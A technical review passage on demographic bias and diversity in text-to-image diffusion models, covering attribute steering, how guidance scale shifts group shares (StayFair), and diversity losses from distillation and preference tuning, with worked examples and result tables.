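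Methods that change the network's activations more directly can reduce the skew further. EquiSteer, for example, reduced the share of women among generated nurses to 57%. Stable Diffusion can also draw a male nurse when the prompt asks for one, so adding "male" to the prompt for images assigned to the male group might help.

Age had a different problem. The classifier's youngest group is 0–19, but an image steered towards "a young person" probably shows someone in their twenties. The classifier would count that person as middle-aged, even though the image fits the description.

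### Weights, batches and linked attributes

The user has to find a suitable weight by trial and error. On the smaller face model, the best image quality came at a weight of 5 for gender and 200 for eyeglasses. Raising the weight for eyeglasses to 600 lowered FD from 0.320 to 0.156 but raised FID from 11.6 to 21.2. On Stable Diffusion, the same weight worked for all three attributes. Checking the group shares at each weight also requires a classifier or a person to count them, so the method still needs some labels.

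The target applies to a whole batch, so the assignment, like the ranking in Text Embedding Steering, doesn't help with a single picture. A small batch also can't represent a small share. If the target is 9% women and a service returns four images, the quota is 0.36 women, which rounds to zero, so women would never appear. The service could avoid this by setting the quota to one woman in 36% of batches and to none in the others.

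Steering one attribute can also shift others. At the strongest steering towards eyeglasses, the FD for gender rose from 0.096 to 0.343, which means the gender split moved from about 7 to 24 percentage points away from even. Balancing each attribute separately may not be enough, because half the people could be women and half could wear eyeglasses, but with all the eyeglasses on men. Score Guidance therefore divides the batch by the first attribute, then divides each part by the second. Tiwary and colleagues used this to aim for equal numbers in all eight combinations of gender, race and eyeglasses. The text version reached an FD of 0.132, compared with 0.408 for Balancing Act and 0.768 without steering.

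d'Audiffret and colleagues tested their method only on faces and only with even targets. The assignment accepts any shares, but they didn't measure how closely the output follows an uneven target such as workforce statistics.

### The same control can remove a group

d'Audiffret and colleagues point out that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. They add that the method makes a chosen distribution enforceable without showing that it is fair. Every method that controls an attribute can be misused in this way, including those that rely on labels. Free-text descriptions make it easier, because an operator could exclude people who wear a headscarf or use a wheelchair without collecting a single labelled image.

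Rewriting prompts gives people much the same power to exclude a group with even less effort, so Debias Anything increases that risk only somewhat. The exclusion would be hard to notice because no single picture would look wrong. To detect it, an outsider would have to generate many pictures and count who appears in them.

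## How the guidance scale shifts group shares: StayFair

Users often raise the guidance scale to make pictures follow the prompt more closely, but this can also change who appears in them. Researchers usually tune and test a correction at a single scale, so a generator balanced at a scale of 7.5 may be unbalanced at 2.5 or 12.5.

### A small advantage raised to a power

In theory, guidance at scale w produces image x for prompt y with a probability proportional to

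p(x) · p(y | x)ʷ

Here p(x) is the probability of the image without a prompt, and p(y | x) measures how well the image fits the prompt, as implied by the network's predictions. A higher w favours images that fit well.

Suppose the generator draws 60% men and 40% women without a prompt. For "lawyer", p(y | x) is 0.8 for every image of a man and 0.7 for every image of a woman. The ratio of men to women is then

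(60 / 40) · (8 / 7)ʷ

At w = 1, the ratio is 1.71, or 63% men. At w = 5, (8/7)⁵ is about 1.95, so the ratio is 2.92, or about 75% men. Men's share reaches 80% at w = 7.5 and 89% at w = 12.5, even though images of men fit the prompt only slightly better.

Guidance doesn't always favour the majority. If the images of women had the 0.8 and those of men the 0.7, the share of men would fall to 43% at w = 5. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a small model trained on coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in 90% of the training images. Strong guidance made the vividly coloured digits even more likely to appear in their usual colours, but none of the nines came out in their usual grey. Grey is the average of all the colours, so it does little to distinguish a nine from what the model draws without a prompt.

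The formula is only an approximation, as the simple cases in *What does guidance do?* illustrate. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a simplified model exactly. In that model, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each kind of picture and concentrates the output around the picture that a starting noise of all zeros would produce. If that picture showed a man, this second effect could also favour men. The 75% therefore illustrates the mechanism and should not be read as a forecast for any generator.

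The direction of the effect is well supported. Roos and colleagues also trained a model on faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. This pattern grew stronger in the generated faces as the guidance scale rose. It could be weaker than in the training images at low scales, but it was stronger at high scales. Whether the model amplified the skew in its training data therefore depended on the guidance scale, which the user sets.

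### Weak Guidance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the obvious remedy, lowering the scale, in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*. They used four occupations, with 1,000 images for each at five scales. At lower scales, the majority gender's share fell, but the images also matched the prompt less well.

StayFair also tested CADS, which replaces part of the prompt with random noise early in denoising. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CADS lowered the largest group's share for both gender and race at every setting, but the images again matched the prompt less well. Increasing variety without naming an attribute can therefore change group shares, but it isn't reliable, because on Stable Diffusion XL CADS made the gender skew among teachers worse.

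Eunji Kim and colleagues then tested whether the unmodified generator can produce the rarer group from a neutral prompt. They generated pictures of female CEOs, added noise to them, and denoised the result with the prompt "A photo of a CEO". Women appeared more often than when the generator started from random noise. The researchers conclude that the starting noises that lead to rarer groups lie close together, in "minority regions". But the noised pictures may still contain faint traces of the originals, so the test is weaker evidence about completely random noise.

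Their method, Weak Guidance, nudges ordinary starting noise towards these regions through the text embedding:

1. Subtract the embedding of an empty prompt from that of "female", and do the same for "male". This gives a direction for each.
2. For each image, draw one of the two at random with equal odds.
3. Add its direction to the prompt's embedding, but only from the marker that ends the text onwards. The part that represents the user's words stays as it was.
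4. Use the changed embedding alone for the first steps, then alternate between it and the original. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the first phase lasts about a tenth of the run.

Across eight occupations on that generator, with 1,000 images each, StayFair reduced the average distance from an even gender split from 40 percentage points to about 16. The share of women rose from 3.0% to 38.9% for CEOs and from 8.1% to 33.4% for doctors, but the share of men among nurses rose only from 0.7% to 3.9%. Fair Diffusion did about equally well on average. EquiSteer's published comparison has identical figures for Fair Diffusion and the unmodified generator, probably taken from this test. EquiSteer came much closer to an even split in that comparison.

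Weak Guidance clearly outperforms Fair Diffusion when the prompt already names a gender. For "a photo of a male nurse", it generated men 90% of the time, compared with 40% for Fair Diffusion. It also barely changed how well pictures matched everyday captions.

Weak Guidance's main weakness is that it seems to depend heavily on the short prompt used in the main test. In the supplementary results, Eunji Kim and colleagues tested 35 occupations with five other wordings, such as "a CEO working" and "a CEO in the workplace". Averaged over these wordings, the share of female CEOs rose only from 3% to 6%, and the share of female mechanics stayed at 3%. Over all 35 occupations, the average distance from an even split fell only from 32.3 to 31.7 points, compared with about 13 for Fair Diffusion.

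Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues ran Fair Diffusion and Weak Guidance at five guidance scales and found that the scale affects them in opposite ways. Fair Diffusion adds an adjustment of fixed strength, which has little effect when the scale is high. Weak Guidance puts the attribute into the prompt's embedding, so its effect is weaker at low scales.

### Model bias and guidance bias

StayFair, the method that Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues propose in *Stay Fair!*, aims to keep group shares the same at every scale. It starts by splitting the total bias into two parts:

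Q_w − T = (Q_w − Q_ref) + (Q_ref − T)

Q_w is a group's share at scale w, Q_ref is its share at a reference scale, and T is the target share. The first bracket is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. For an unmodified generator, the reference scale is w = 1, where guidance has no effect. For a corrected generator, it is the scale used for the correction.

If the target is 50% women and a generator draws 40% at the reference scale and 25% at w = 5, its model bias is −10 points and its guidance bias at w = 5 is −15 points. A generator with a model bias of −10 points and a guidance bias of +10 points at some scale looks fair at that scale because the two cancel out. Audits at a single scale, such as the one by Gupta and Brown, measure only the sum of the two biases.

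### When the shares stay constant

Guidance leaves the theoretical group shares unchanged if p(y | x) has the same distribution in every group, a condition known as strong demographic parity. The average of p(y | x)ʷ is then the same for every group at any guidance scale w. An equal average of p(y | x) alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose p(y | x) is 0.5 for every image of a woman, 0.4 for half the images of men, and 0.6 for the other half. Both groups average 0.5, but at w = 5 the average of p(y | x)⁵ is 0.044 for the men and 0.031 for the women, so an even split becomes 58% men.

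The proof covers the theoretical distribution. For the images a sampler produces, Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues prove the result only under restrictive assumptions, including that the data follow a bell-shaped distribution.

Classifier guidance allows a fairly direct test, because a separate classifier supplies p(y | x). Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues trained one with an extra penalty for scoring men and women differently, and used it to steer a model of celebrity faces. The penalty reduced the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across eight guidance scales from 20.6 percentage points to 3.5 for "smiling", and from 39.2 to 12.4 for "blond hair".

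### Shifting the empty prompt

Text-to-image generators normally use classifier-free guidance, which has no separate classifier to train. It moves the image away from the network's prediction for the empty prompt, so the groups in that prediction affect the result. StayFair therefore changes the empty prompt.

Suppose a generator draws 80% men for "firefighter" at guidance scale w = 1 and 40% men for the empty prompt. The ratios of men to women are 4 and 2/3. The first is 6 times the second, so in the simplified theory each further unit of guidance multiplies the firefighter ratio by 6. At w = 2 that ratio is 24, or 96% men. If the empty prompt also gave 80% men, the factor would be 1 and the share would stay at 80%.

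StayFair therefore shifts the empty prompt's embedding E(∅) along the line between two opposing descriptions:

E(∅_y) = E(∅) + α · [E("male") − E("female")] / ‖E("male") − E("female")‖

The number α sets the size and direction of the shift, and it differs between prompts. For an unmodified generator, the noise estimate becomes

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, y) + (w − 1) · [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, ∅_y)]

This takes no more runs of the network than ordinary guidance, but α has to be found first. The search version generates images at low, middle and high scales with several values of α and picks the value that keeps the shares steadiest. A quicker version generates five images at the lowest scale and five at the highest, counts the women in each set, and looks up α in a table built from earlier searches.

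### Results across five scales

Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues tested the search version on three generators, using the prompt "A photo of the face of a [occupation]" for 33 occupations. They generated 300 images per occupation at each of five scales and used CLIP to label gender. The table shows how far the gender split was from even at each occupation's worst scale, in percentage points, averaged over the occupations.

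| Generator | Scales | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 43.0 | 36.6 |
| FLUX.2 | 1 to 5 | 44.3 | 36.0 |

StayFair also measures the range, the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across guidance scales. On FLUX.2, the average range fell from 15.9 points to 8.4. Scores for image quality and prompt matching hardly changed.

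Some of the remaining 8.4 points may be chance, because the highest of five noisy counts nearly always exceeds the lowest. If each image had a 10% chance of showing a woman at every scale, and each scale were tested with 100 independent images, the highest and lowest shares would differ by about 7 points on average. Using the same starting noise at every scale would reduce this gap.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved least, probably because its tested scales began at 2.5. In a test with coloured digits, about two thirds of the total shift occurred between the two lowest scales. The same test gives strong evidence that guidance itself sets the direction of the shift, because steering one generator with two classifiers trained on opposite colour patterns moved the colour shares in opposite directions.

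Group shares also shift with the guidance scale in generators that have already been corrected. Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose weights had been changed to balance the output at w = 7.5, one by fine-tuning and the other by Unified Concept Editing, which edits the layers that read the prompt. They also repeated each correction with randomly varied scales and with a separate model for each scale. The table gives the range in percentage points.

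| Version | Fine-tuning | Unified Concept Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected at one scale | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Corrected at random scales | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| A separate model for each scale | 17.9 | 30.6 |
| Corrected at one scale, plus StayFair | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Separate models did badly because each had its own leftover skew, so the group shares jumped from one scale to the next. StayFair did better than either extension but barely changed the average distance from an even split, which for the fine-tuned generator was 14.1 points without StayFair and 13.8 with it.

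### Why male majorities grow more often

Girrbach and colleagues compared generated images with the US workforce and found that the generators almost always exaggerated male majorities. The Flux models also exaggerated female majorities more often than they reduced them, but the Stable Diffusion models did the opposite.

Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues tested how guidance affects group shares, using 25 occupations and four prompt wordings. Raising the scale on FLUX.2 increased the majority's share in 96.2% of cases where men are the workforce majority, but in only 39.6% of those where women are. When the majority's share grew, it rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points for men and 13.1 for women. The difference was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where the majority's share increased in 75.0% of cases for men and 70.8% for women.

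StayFair attributes this to an empty prompt that leans female. On FLUX.2, the share of women tended to rise with the guidance scale only if it started above about 63%, and tended to fall if it started lower. In the simplified theory, this crossing point is the empty prompt's own share of women, and an occupation that starts at 55% women would fall to about 24% at w = 5. The crossing point was 61% on Stable Diffusion 3 but below 50% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the explanation doesn't imply that every generator favours men.

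Shifting the empty prompt towards "male" moved the crossing point to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. This is good evidence that the empty prompt can control the asymmetry, but weaker evidence that it caused it, since the shift could also offset a skew from another source. The workforce categories also add some noise. Photographers count as female-majority because 50.7% of them are women, so a small change in the statistics would reverse the label.

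The crossing point may also explain why wording matters so much, since rewording a prompt can move an occupation across it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that the share of women among accountants drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranged from 5.4% to 45.2% across four prompts. Women made up 29.8% of the accountants in the training images, so one prompt exaggerated the male majority and the other three reduced it.

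### Other sampling settings matter too

StayFair corrects for the guidance scale, but Roos and colleagues found that the number of denoising steps also changes group shares. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. A score that predicts human preferences levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising. Using fewer steps could save computation and slightly reduce the skew, but nearly all the lawyers would still be men.

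The cause is uncertain. In Roos and colleagues' small models of digits, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise during the run. They suggest that each addition gives a picture another chance to switch to the more common kind. That can't explain the results for lawyers, because the sampler used there added no fresh noise. For runs with few steps, they suggest that numerical errors early on push some pictures towards rarer outcomes.

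Services also save steps by replacing a slow generator with a faster one trained to imitate it. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such pairs on 48 kinds of object whose colour the prompt left open. The colours shifted in every pair, so an audit of the slow generator doesn't cover its faster version. The direction of the shift varied. Two of the replacements drew fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, and a FLUX replacement did the reverse.

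### Model bias remains large

Keeping the shares constant doesn't make them even. With StayFair, FLUX.2's split at each occupation's worst guidance scale was still an average of 36 points from even, or 86 to 14.

A different team, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), found the same problem in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They tested three occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points from an even split. The table gives their intervals for the largest gap at any scale, in percentage points.

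| Prompt | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 37 to 47 | 16 to 26 |
| Librarian | 41 to 51 | 34 to 44 |
| Scientist | 7 to 17 | 4 to 14 |

Images of lawyers and librarians failed with both kinds of guidance, and the result for scientists was inconclusive. Rahman and colleagues trained a small network to predict how male each finished picture would look, and used it for these intervals instead of generating every image, which was about 19 times faster. In 18 of 24 checks, its predictions were within the differences expected from sampling alone. The intervals don't include the network's errors, so they are somewhat too narrow, but the gaps for lawyers and librarians are far above the limit.

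The search for α is also a practical obstacle because users have to repeat it for each new prompt. The quicker version needs only ten images but is less effective. On prompts that weren't in its table, it lowered the range on Stable Diffusion 3 from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search lowered it to 7.8. A badly chosen α can increase the skew.

Nearly all the tests treat gender as binary. In one test with four racial groups on Stable Diffusion 3, the range fell from 20.2 to 16.0. The researchers had to choose a separate direction for each occupation, based on which group gained the most share and which lost the most as the scale rose. In some occupations the largest group lost share to a smaller one, so knowing which group is largest is not enough to choose the direction.

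## The trade-off between diversity, realism and consistency across models

Changing a generator's settings to improve one measure often worsens another. A Pareto front separates the losses that are avoidable from those that are not. It contains every setting that no other setting beats, where beating means being at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose someone tests four settings of a generator and scores each from 0 to 1:

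| Setting | Diversity | Realism | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

B beats D on all three measures, so there is no reason to use D. None of A, B and C beats another, so they form the front. Choosing among them means deciding how much diversity to give up for realism and consistency. A new method that scored 0.60, 0.70 and 0.88 would beat B and move the front outwards.

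### The fronts of 2022 and 2023 models

Astolfi and colleagues drew such fronts in 2024, mostly for models from the two previous years. Four of the models turn text into images: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and SDXL Turbo, which was distilled from XL (trained to imitate it in fewer steps). The other three can also take an image as input. RDM looks up similar pictures in a database, unCLIP (a variant of Stable Diffusion 2.1) works from an image's CLIP embedding, and PerCo compresses a photograph to very little data and generates a plausible reconstruction.

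They varied four settings:

- Guidance scale: six values from 1.01 to 12.5 for the Stable Diffusion models, except SDXL Turbo, which they ran without this setting.
- Filtering: generate a set of images and keep only the 10, 20 or 50% with the highest CLIPScore.
- Retrieval: give RDM between 1 and 20 similar pictures.
- Compression: let PerCo keep between 0.002 and 0.01 bits per pixel. At the lowest rate, a 512 × 512 photograph shrinks to about 66 bytes.

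With captions from COCO, realism and consistency mostly rose together while diversity fell. Stable Diffusion XL followed prompts best, passing at least 95% of the question-answering checks at its best setting, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the most varied images for a single prompt. SDXL Turbo had the highest precision, but only slightly higher than Stable Diffusion 2.1, and its images were much less varied. Astolfi and colleagues attribute this to the adversarial training used to distil it.

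How models rank on realism depends on the measure. XL was far from the front when precision measured realism, probably because its images were smooth and lacked fine detail. When DreamSim compared each image with real photographs for the same caption, XL was the most realistic.

Guidance had the largest effect of the four settings. Most of the gain in consistency came between guidance scales of 1.01 and 3, and realism usually stopped improving above 7.5. Filtering also raised realism and consistency and lowered diversity, but less than guidance did. Retrieving more pictures made little difference. Stronger compression made PerCo's reconstructions of a photograph more varied but much less realistic, and hardly affected their consistency.

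Astolfi and colleagues generated 180 images for each of 162 object-region combinations from GeoDE, using prompts such as "car in Africa" and varying only the guidance scale. Africa and West Asia had the worst Pareto fronts for realism and diversity, and the gaps between regions were wider at higher realism. The newer models narrowed the regional gaps in consistency but widened those in realism. SDXL brought Africa's diversity and consistency closer to Europe's, but SDXL Turbo lost much of that gain. The oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, appeared on the front of nearly every region.

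The evidence about guidance is strong because only guidance changed within each comparison. There is weaker evidence that newer models are less diverse, since it comes from four text-to-image models in one family, and these models also differ in size, training data and text encoders.

### Newer models mostly continue the pattern

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) later compared more model families, testing 13 open models from 2022 to 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 kinds of object, using only the object's name as the prompt. They trained an image classifier on these images and tested it on real photographs. If a generator draws every goose the same way, a classifier trained on its images should fail on most real geese. The table gives some of the accuracies as percentages. A classifier trained on real photographs reached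 73.0%.

| Generator | Original | Distilled version |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5 | 10.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 28.2 | 15.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | – |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | – |

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 97.9% on new pictures from the same model, so it had learned its narrow set of examples very well. The oldest model did best and one of the newest did worst, though the decline over time isn't steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than XL.

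Classifier accuracy is an indirect measure of diversity. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that poorly rendered textures and fine detail also lowered accuracy. They generated most of the images at 512 × 512 pixels, which may have put models designed for larger images at a disadvantage. Their direct measure of diversity, coverage, supports the conclusion about diversity, because generators that covered more of the real photographs generally produced better classifiers.

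Detailed captions written from real photographs raised coverage, especially for the models that did worst with plain names. So the newer models can still produce much of the missing variety, but only when the prompt specifies it.

*OneIG-Bench* (2025), a test suite, scores both diversity and alignment, its term for consistency with the prompt. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which presents a new generator, lists several models' scores on that test. Alignment rises from 0.553 for Janus-Pro to 0.688 for SDXL and 0.819 for Lumina 2.0, while diversity falls from 0.365 to 0.296 to 0.216. This pattern does not hold among the best-aligned models, where Qwen-Image scores higher than OpenAI's GPT Image 1 on both alignment (0.882 against 0.851) and diversity (0.197 against 0.151).

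*OneIG-Bench* considers diversity scores informative only when comparing models with similar alignment, since images that ignore the prompt can also score as diverse. It reports that Kolors 2.0 has outstanding diversity with no loss of alignment, so newer models aren't necessarily less diverse.

### Distillation: the training objective matters

Comparing a distilled model with the slower original, called its teacher, is more informative about lost diversity than comparing models from different years, which can't show which training stage caused the loss.

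In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for five pairs, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. They measured how often at least one of several images met a prompt's requirements.

Suppose the teacher succeeds half the time on each of two prompts, while the distilled model always succeeds on one and succeeds 10% of the time on the other. With one image per prompt, the distilled model has the higher average success rate, 55% to 50%. With four images per prompt, where only one has to succeed, the teacher's rate is higher, 94% to 67%, because its attempts vary enough that at least one usually succeeds on each prompt.

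With one image per prompt, all five distilled models outscored the teacher on all four benchmarks. With up to 256 images per prompt, the teacher overtook them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Distillation also made the images more alike. On three prompts that both models always got right, images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart in CLIP's feature space as those from its distilled version.

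The four exceptions all came from one model, LCM-SDXL, which learned to follow its teacher's denoising path in fewer steps. To test whether the training objective explained this, Wang and colleagues distilled FLUX.1-dev with three different objectives, keeping the teacher, the training images and the number of steps the same:

- DMD2 matches the student's overall output to the teacher's, and adds a second network that tries to distinguish the student's images from real ones.
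- ADD uses such a second network without the matching.
- MeanFlow teaches the student the average direction in which the teacher moves an image over a longer stretch of denoising.

DMD2's images became much more alike as training went on. ADD's images were less varied than the teacher's throughout. MeanFlow kept diversity nearly constant, and its best of 64 images per prompt scored higher than the teacher's. This is good evidence that distillation doesn't have to reduce diversity and that the choice of objective matters a great deal.

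The matching objective in DMD2 is based on a Kullback–Leibler divergence that averages over the student's images, so it barely penalises the student for leaving out a rare kind of image. If the teacher shows women in 3% of its firefighter images and the student never does, the penalty is ln(1/0.97), or about 0.03 nats. If the student instead produced a kind of image that the teacher never makes, the penalty would be infinite. The ideal solution still keeps the 3%, but real training only approximates it and can drop a rare group with little penalty.

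Replacing the first denoising step can recover most of the diversity a model loses in distillation. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, replaced the first of four steps in a distilled Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with the teacher's version, which raised the diversity score from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's 0.269. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) had already used this substitution on SDXL, where the distilled model determines the composition in its first step, while the original takes about 30% of its steps.

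Tang and colleagues avoided running the teacher each time by training a small set of numbers that adjusts the network only during the first step. The distilled model's own weights stay fixed. On a distilled FLUX.1-dev, diversity rose by 48% and FID improved from 40.2 to 34.7. FID also improves when images are more varied, so the better score doesn't establish that each picture became more realistic. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 3.5 Medium, diversity rose by about 40%, while scores that predict human preferences fell by only 0.7 to 2.8%.

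### Why choosing the most pleasing image lowers variety

Filtering reduces diversity even if the generator doesn't change. Suppose 10% of its portraits are close-ups in golden evening light, and a scoring program always ranks them highest. If a service generates ten portraits and shows the user the one with the highest score, at least one of the ten is a golden close-up 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so that style rises from 10% of the portraits generated to 65% of those shown. The program scores each picture separately, so differing from pictures that users have already seen doesn't raise a picture's score.

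Preference tuning builds this selection into the weights. The generator produces images, a reward model trained on human choices scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the ideal result of this training:

tuned(x | y) ∝ original(x | y) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is the reward for image x with prompt y, and β sets how strongly training holds the generator to its original behaviour. The exponential works as it does in guidance, with 1/β as the strength. If two images start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, training makes that image 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the generator produces only the highest-scoring image.

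The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium when the reward was PickScore, which predicts which images people prefer. Diversity is measured with the Vendi Score.

| Version | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.17 | 72.7 |
| Ordinary tuning | 0.74 | 36.2 |
| With a penalty for leaving the original behaviour | 0.74 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 44.0 |

Among other changes, DRIFT, the method by Liu and colleagues, gives an extra reward to images that differ from others generated from the same prompt. It beats ordinary tuning on both measures, but its output is still far less varied than the model's was before tuning.

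Preference tuning can also make the generator follow prompts less accurately. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared tuned versions of FLUX.1-dev. Tuning with Flow-GRPO raised the preference score it trained on from 0.310 to 0.367, but accuracy on prompts about objects and their positions fell from 0.663 to 0.517. A measure of how many artistic styles the generator covered also fell, from 0.179 to 0.044.

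Chen and colleagues think that the reward model's biases cause much of this, since it scores smooth, glossy pictures higher even when the prompt describes something else. Their method first learns a correction to the reward model and then tunes the generator with the corrected scores. The preference score rose to 0.343 and style coverage to 0.253, both above the untuned generator's scores, while accuracy on the object prompts fell only to 0.636. But because their prompts name the desired styles and faces, the test measures what the generator can do on request, and it is unclear whether a plain prompt gives more variety.

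Distillation and preference tuning can both reduce diversity, but neither explains why Stable Diffusion XL, even before distillation, produced less varied images than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The choice of training images may have contributed, but Astolfi and colleagues couldn't test this because most developers don't disclose how they filter their data.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Astolfi and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is fundamental. In principle, it mostly isn't. A thousand photographs of different dogs are all realistic, all match the prompt "a dog", and vary a lot. A generator that reproduced such photographs in their real proportions would be just as realistic, consistent and diverse.

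Even for a perfect generator, the prompt limits how varied realistic and correct pictures can be. Pictures that match "a red cube on a white table" have to be more alike than pictures that match "a toy". Once a set is as varied as the real scenes that fit the prompt, any further variety has to come from unrealistic or wrong pictures, as when Gemini varied the people in historical scenes. Maximising a preference score limits variety more strictly, because if one image scores higher than all others, showing anything else lowers the average. Maximising realism doesn't have this effect, because many different pictures can look equally real.

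Current generators also draw some subjects badly. Suppose 90% of a generator's pictures of a common subject look real, but only 40% of its pictures of a rare one do. Raising the rare subject's share of the output from 10% to 50% then lowers the share of all pictures that look real from 85% to 65%. The added variety lowers realism only because the generator draws the rare subject less well than the common one.

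Several methods have improved this trade-off without retraining. Chamfer Guidance, which steers images towards a few real photographs, raised both precision and coverage on GeoDE. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) selects better starting noise and reports more diversity at any given level of realism, even when combined with methods that act during denoising. *Letting Trajectories Spread* (2025) pushes the images in a batch apart as they form, and improved the balance of precision and recall at most guidance scales. The feature self-guidance of Bhat and colleagues made the output of Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5 more varied and only marginally changed how well images matched their prompts.

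Selection can help too, if the program scores the set as a whole. Suppose two nearly identical portraits score 0.90 and 0.89 for quality and a very different one scores 0.80. Picking the best two individually gives the near-copies, but adding a bonus of 0.5 for a pair that differs favours the first and third. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) selects sets for quality and diversity together. On FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, its method balanced the two better than changing the guidance scale or using particle guidance, and users preferred its images for both quality and diversity.

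These results make a fixed limit implausible for today's generators. Each method still has its own Pareto front, and pushing its settings far enough will usually reduce diversity, realism or consistency.

### Fairness as a further measure

Making images more diverse doesn't necessarily change the share of each group. Giving nine female nurses and one male nurse different ages, poses and wards would make the pictures more varied, but the fairness discrepancy (FD) from an even gender split would stay at 0.57. The higher diversity scores reported by Tang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are therefore not evidence that group shares improved.

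Equal shares don't guarantee varied or fair portrayals either. Suppose another program replaces four of the women with men, so that FD falls to zero. All five women might be comforting a patient, and all five men reading a monitor. The set then has only two scenes, each tied to one gender. A low diversity score would reveal the repetition, but to find the stereotype, an auditor would have to count the tasks separately for women and men.

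Including FD can also change which settings belong on the front. In the example with four settings, suppose D has an FD of 0.05 and the other three have FDs above 0.40. B still beats D on diversity, realism and consistency, so those three measures alone would exclude D. Adding FD puts D on the front because it is the only setting close to an even split. This is more likely to matter with guidance, because changing the guidance scale also shifts group shares, so FD can vary along a front.

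As more measures are added, fewer settings are worse than some other setting on all of them, so more settings stay on the front and it becomes less useful for choosing one. A practical solution is to set a limit first, such as an FD below 0.10 for every occupation, and compare only the settings that meet it.
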